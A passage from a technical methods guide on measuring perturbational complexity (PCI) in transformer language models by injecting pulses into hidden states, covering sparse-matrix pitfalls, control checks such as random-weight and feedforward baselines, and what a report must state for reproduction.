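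PCI can be misleadingly high when the matrix is almost empty. Suppose only one of the 1,560 entries in the earlier example is a 1, somewhere past the middle. The sequence breaks into only three patterns, but H is so close to zero that the formula gives a PCI of about 2.6, nearly four times the highest value in Casali's waking subjects. Casali's team warn that the index is reliable only when the pulse produces a significant response. Researchers should therefore set a minimum share of active entries before they look at the scores.

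If the experimenter averages over many prompts, each condition needs the same number of prompts, because PCIst in waking people rose as researchers averaged more trials. The researchers who compared resting, running and anaesthetised mice therefore matched the number of trials, at about 51 per condition.

### Checks on a finished result

The following checks show whether a time course depends on a choice the experimenter could have made differently. A result that fails a check may still be useful, but the failure changes what the result describes.

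| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on a second time axis | The conclusion reverses, or it concerns the order of two states that have no path between them |
| Compare a fixed-token run with a free-running run | The response is present only when the text changes, but the report attributes it to the network's internal state |
| Compare a run with cached states and one that recomputes them | With recomputation and unchanged text, the response continues after the pulsed pass |
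| Process the same text in parallel and token by token | The values differ by more than two clean runs do, or a rhythm appears in only one version |
| Use a network with random weights | The untrained network gives the same time course or score |
| Use a feedforward control | A network without memory still responds at later steps, or scores as high as the network under study |

Repeating an analysis along another axis, such as token position, can reveal effects that the original could not. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured how skipping a layer changes the contributions of later layers, and found that layers in the second half of the network had little influence on the layers after them. It then skipped layers for earlier tokens only and measured the effect on later tokens. A layer with little influence on the current prediction could still store information that later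 tokens use, so the first measurement alone could not show how much the layer matters.

If a response survives recomputation when the text hasn't changed, the code is usually applying the pulse again at each pass. A response can also stop abruptly at the same token in every channel because the software has rebuilt the cache. Both faults are easier to spot if the program logs when it applies the pulse and when it discards cached states.

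Parallel and token-by-token processing should agree when the text is fixed. Comparing them often catches simple mistakes, such as applying a pulse to one token in one mode and to every token in the other. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, a forum post whose author calls it very speculative, also claims that any experience a transformer had would be identical in the two modes, but the check only requires the computations to be equivalent.

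A random network is a fair control only if its weights have a realistic size, since larger weights alone can turn a fading response into a growing one. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix keeps their sizes but removes their learned arrangement. The text should be fixed in this test, because an untrained model writes nonsense, and its text would differ from the trained model's for reasons unrelated to the pulse.

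The feedforward control should receive the same inputs that the network under study received in its clean run, so that any later response indicates a fault in the procedure. The control should not be an unrolled copy of a recurrent network, because the copy would reproduce every value of the original.

It also helps to look at states that the pulse cannot reach. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* includes a diagram with a column for each token and a row for each block, shaded to show the injected states and those that later attention can affect. Overlaying the recorded differences on such a diagram makes any difference outside the pulse's reach easy to spot.

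### What a report must state

Another laboratory needs the following to reproduce a time course:

- The exact model, its number format, the hardware and software, and whether the program kept cached states.
- The time axis, what one step consists of, and whether the text was fixed. For a free-running run, the sampling settings, the seeds and the first token that changed.
- The layer, token and direction of the pulse, its size relative to the state it altered, how long it lasted, and how many onsets the experimenter tried.
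- The channels, how the experimenter chose them, and their order in the matrix.
- The first and last steps of the baseline and the response, with a plot of the index against window length.
- The threshold for a response, the comparison behind it, and the score that the same procedure gives when there is no pulse.
- The formula for the index and the order in which the program read the matrix, together with the number of patterns, the number of entries and the share of ones.
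- The number of runs in each condition and the result of every control, including those that failed.
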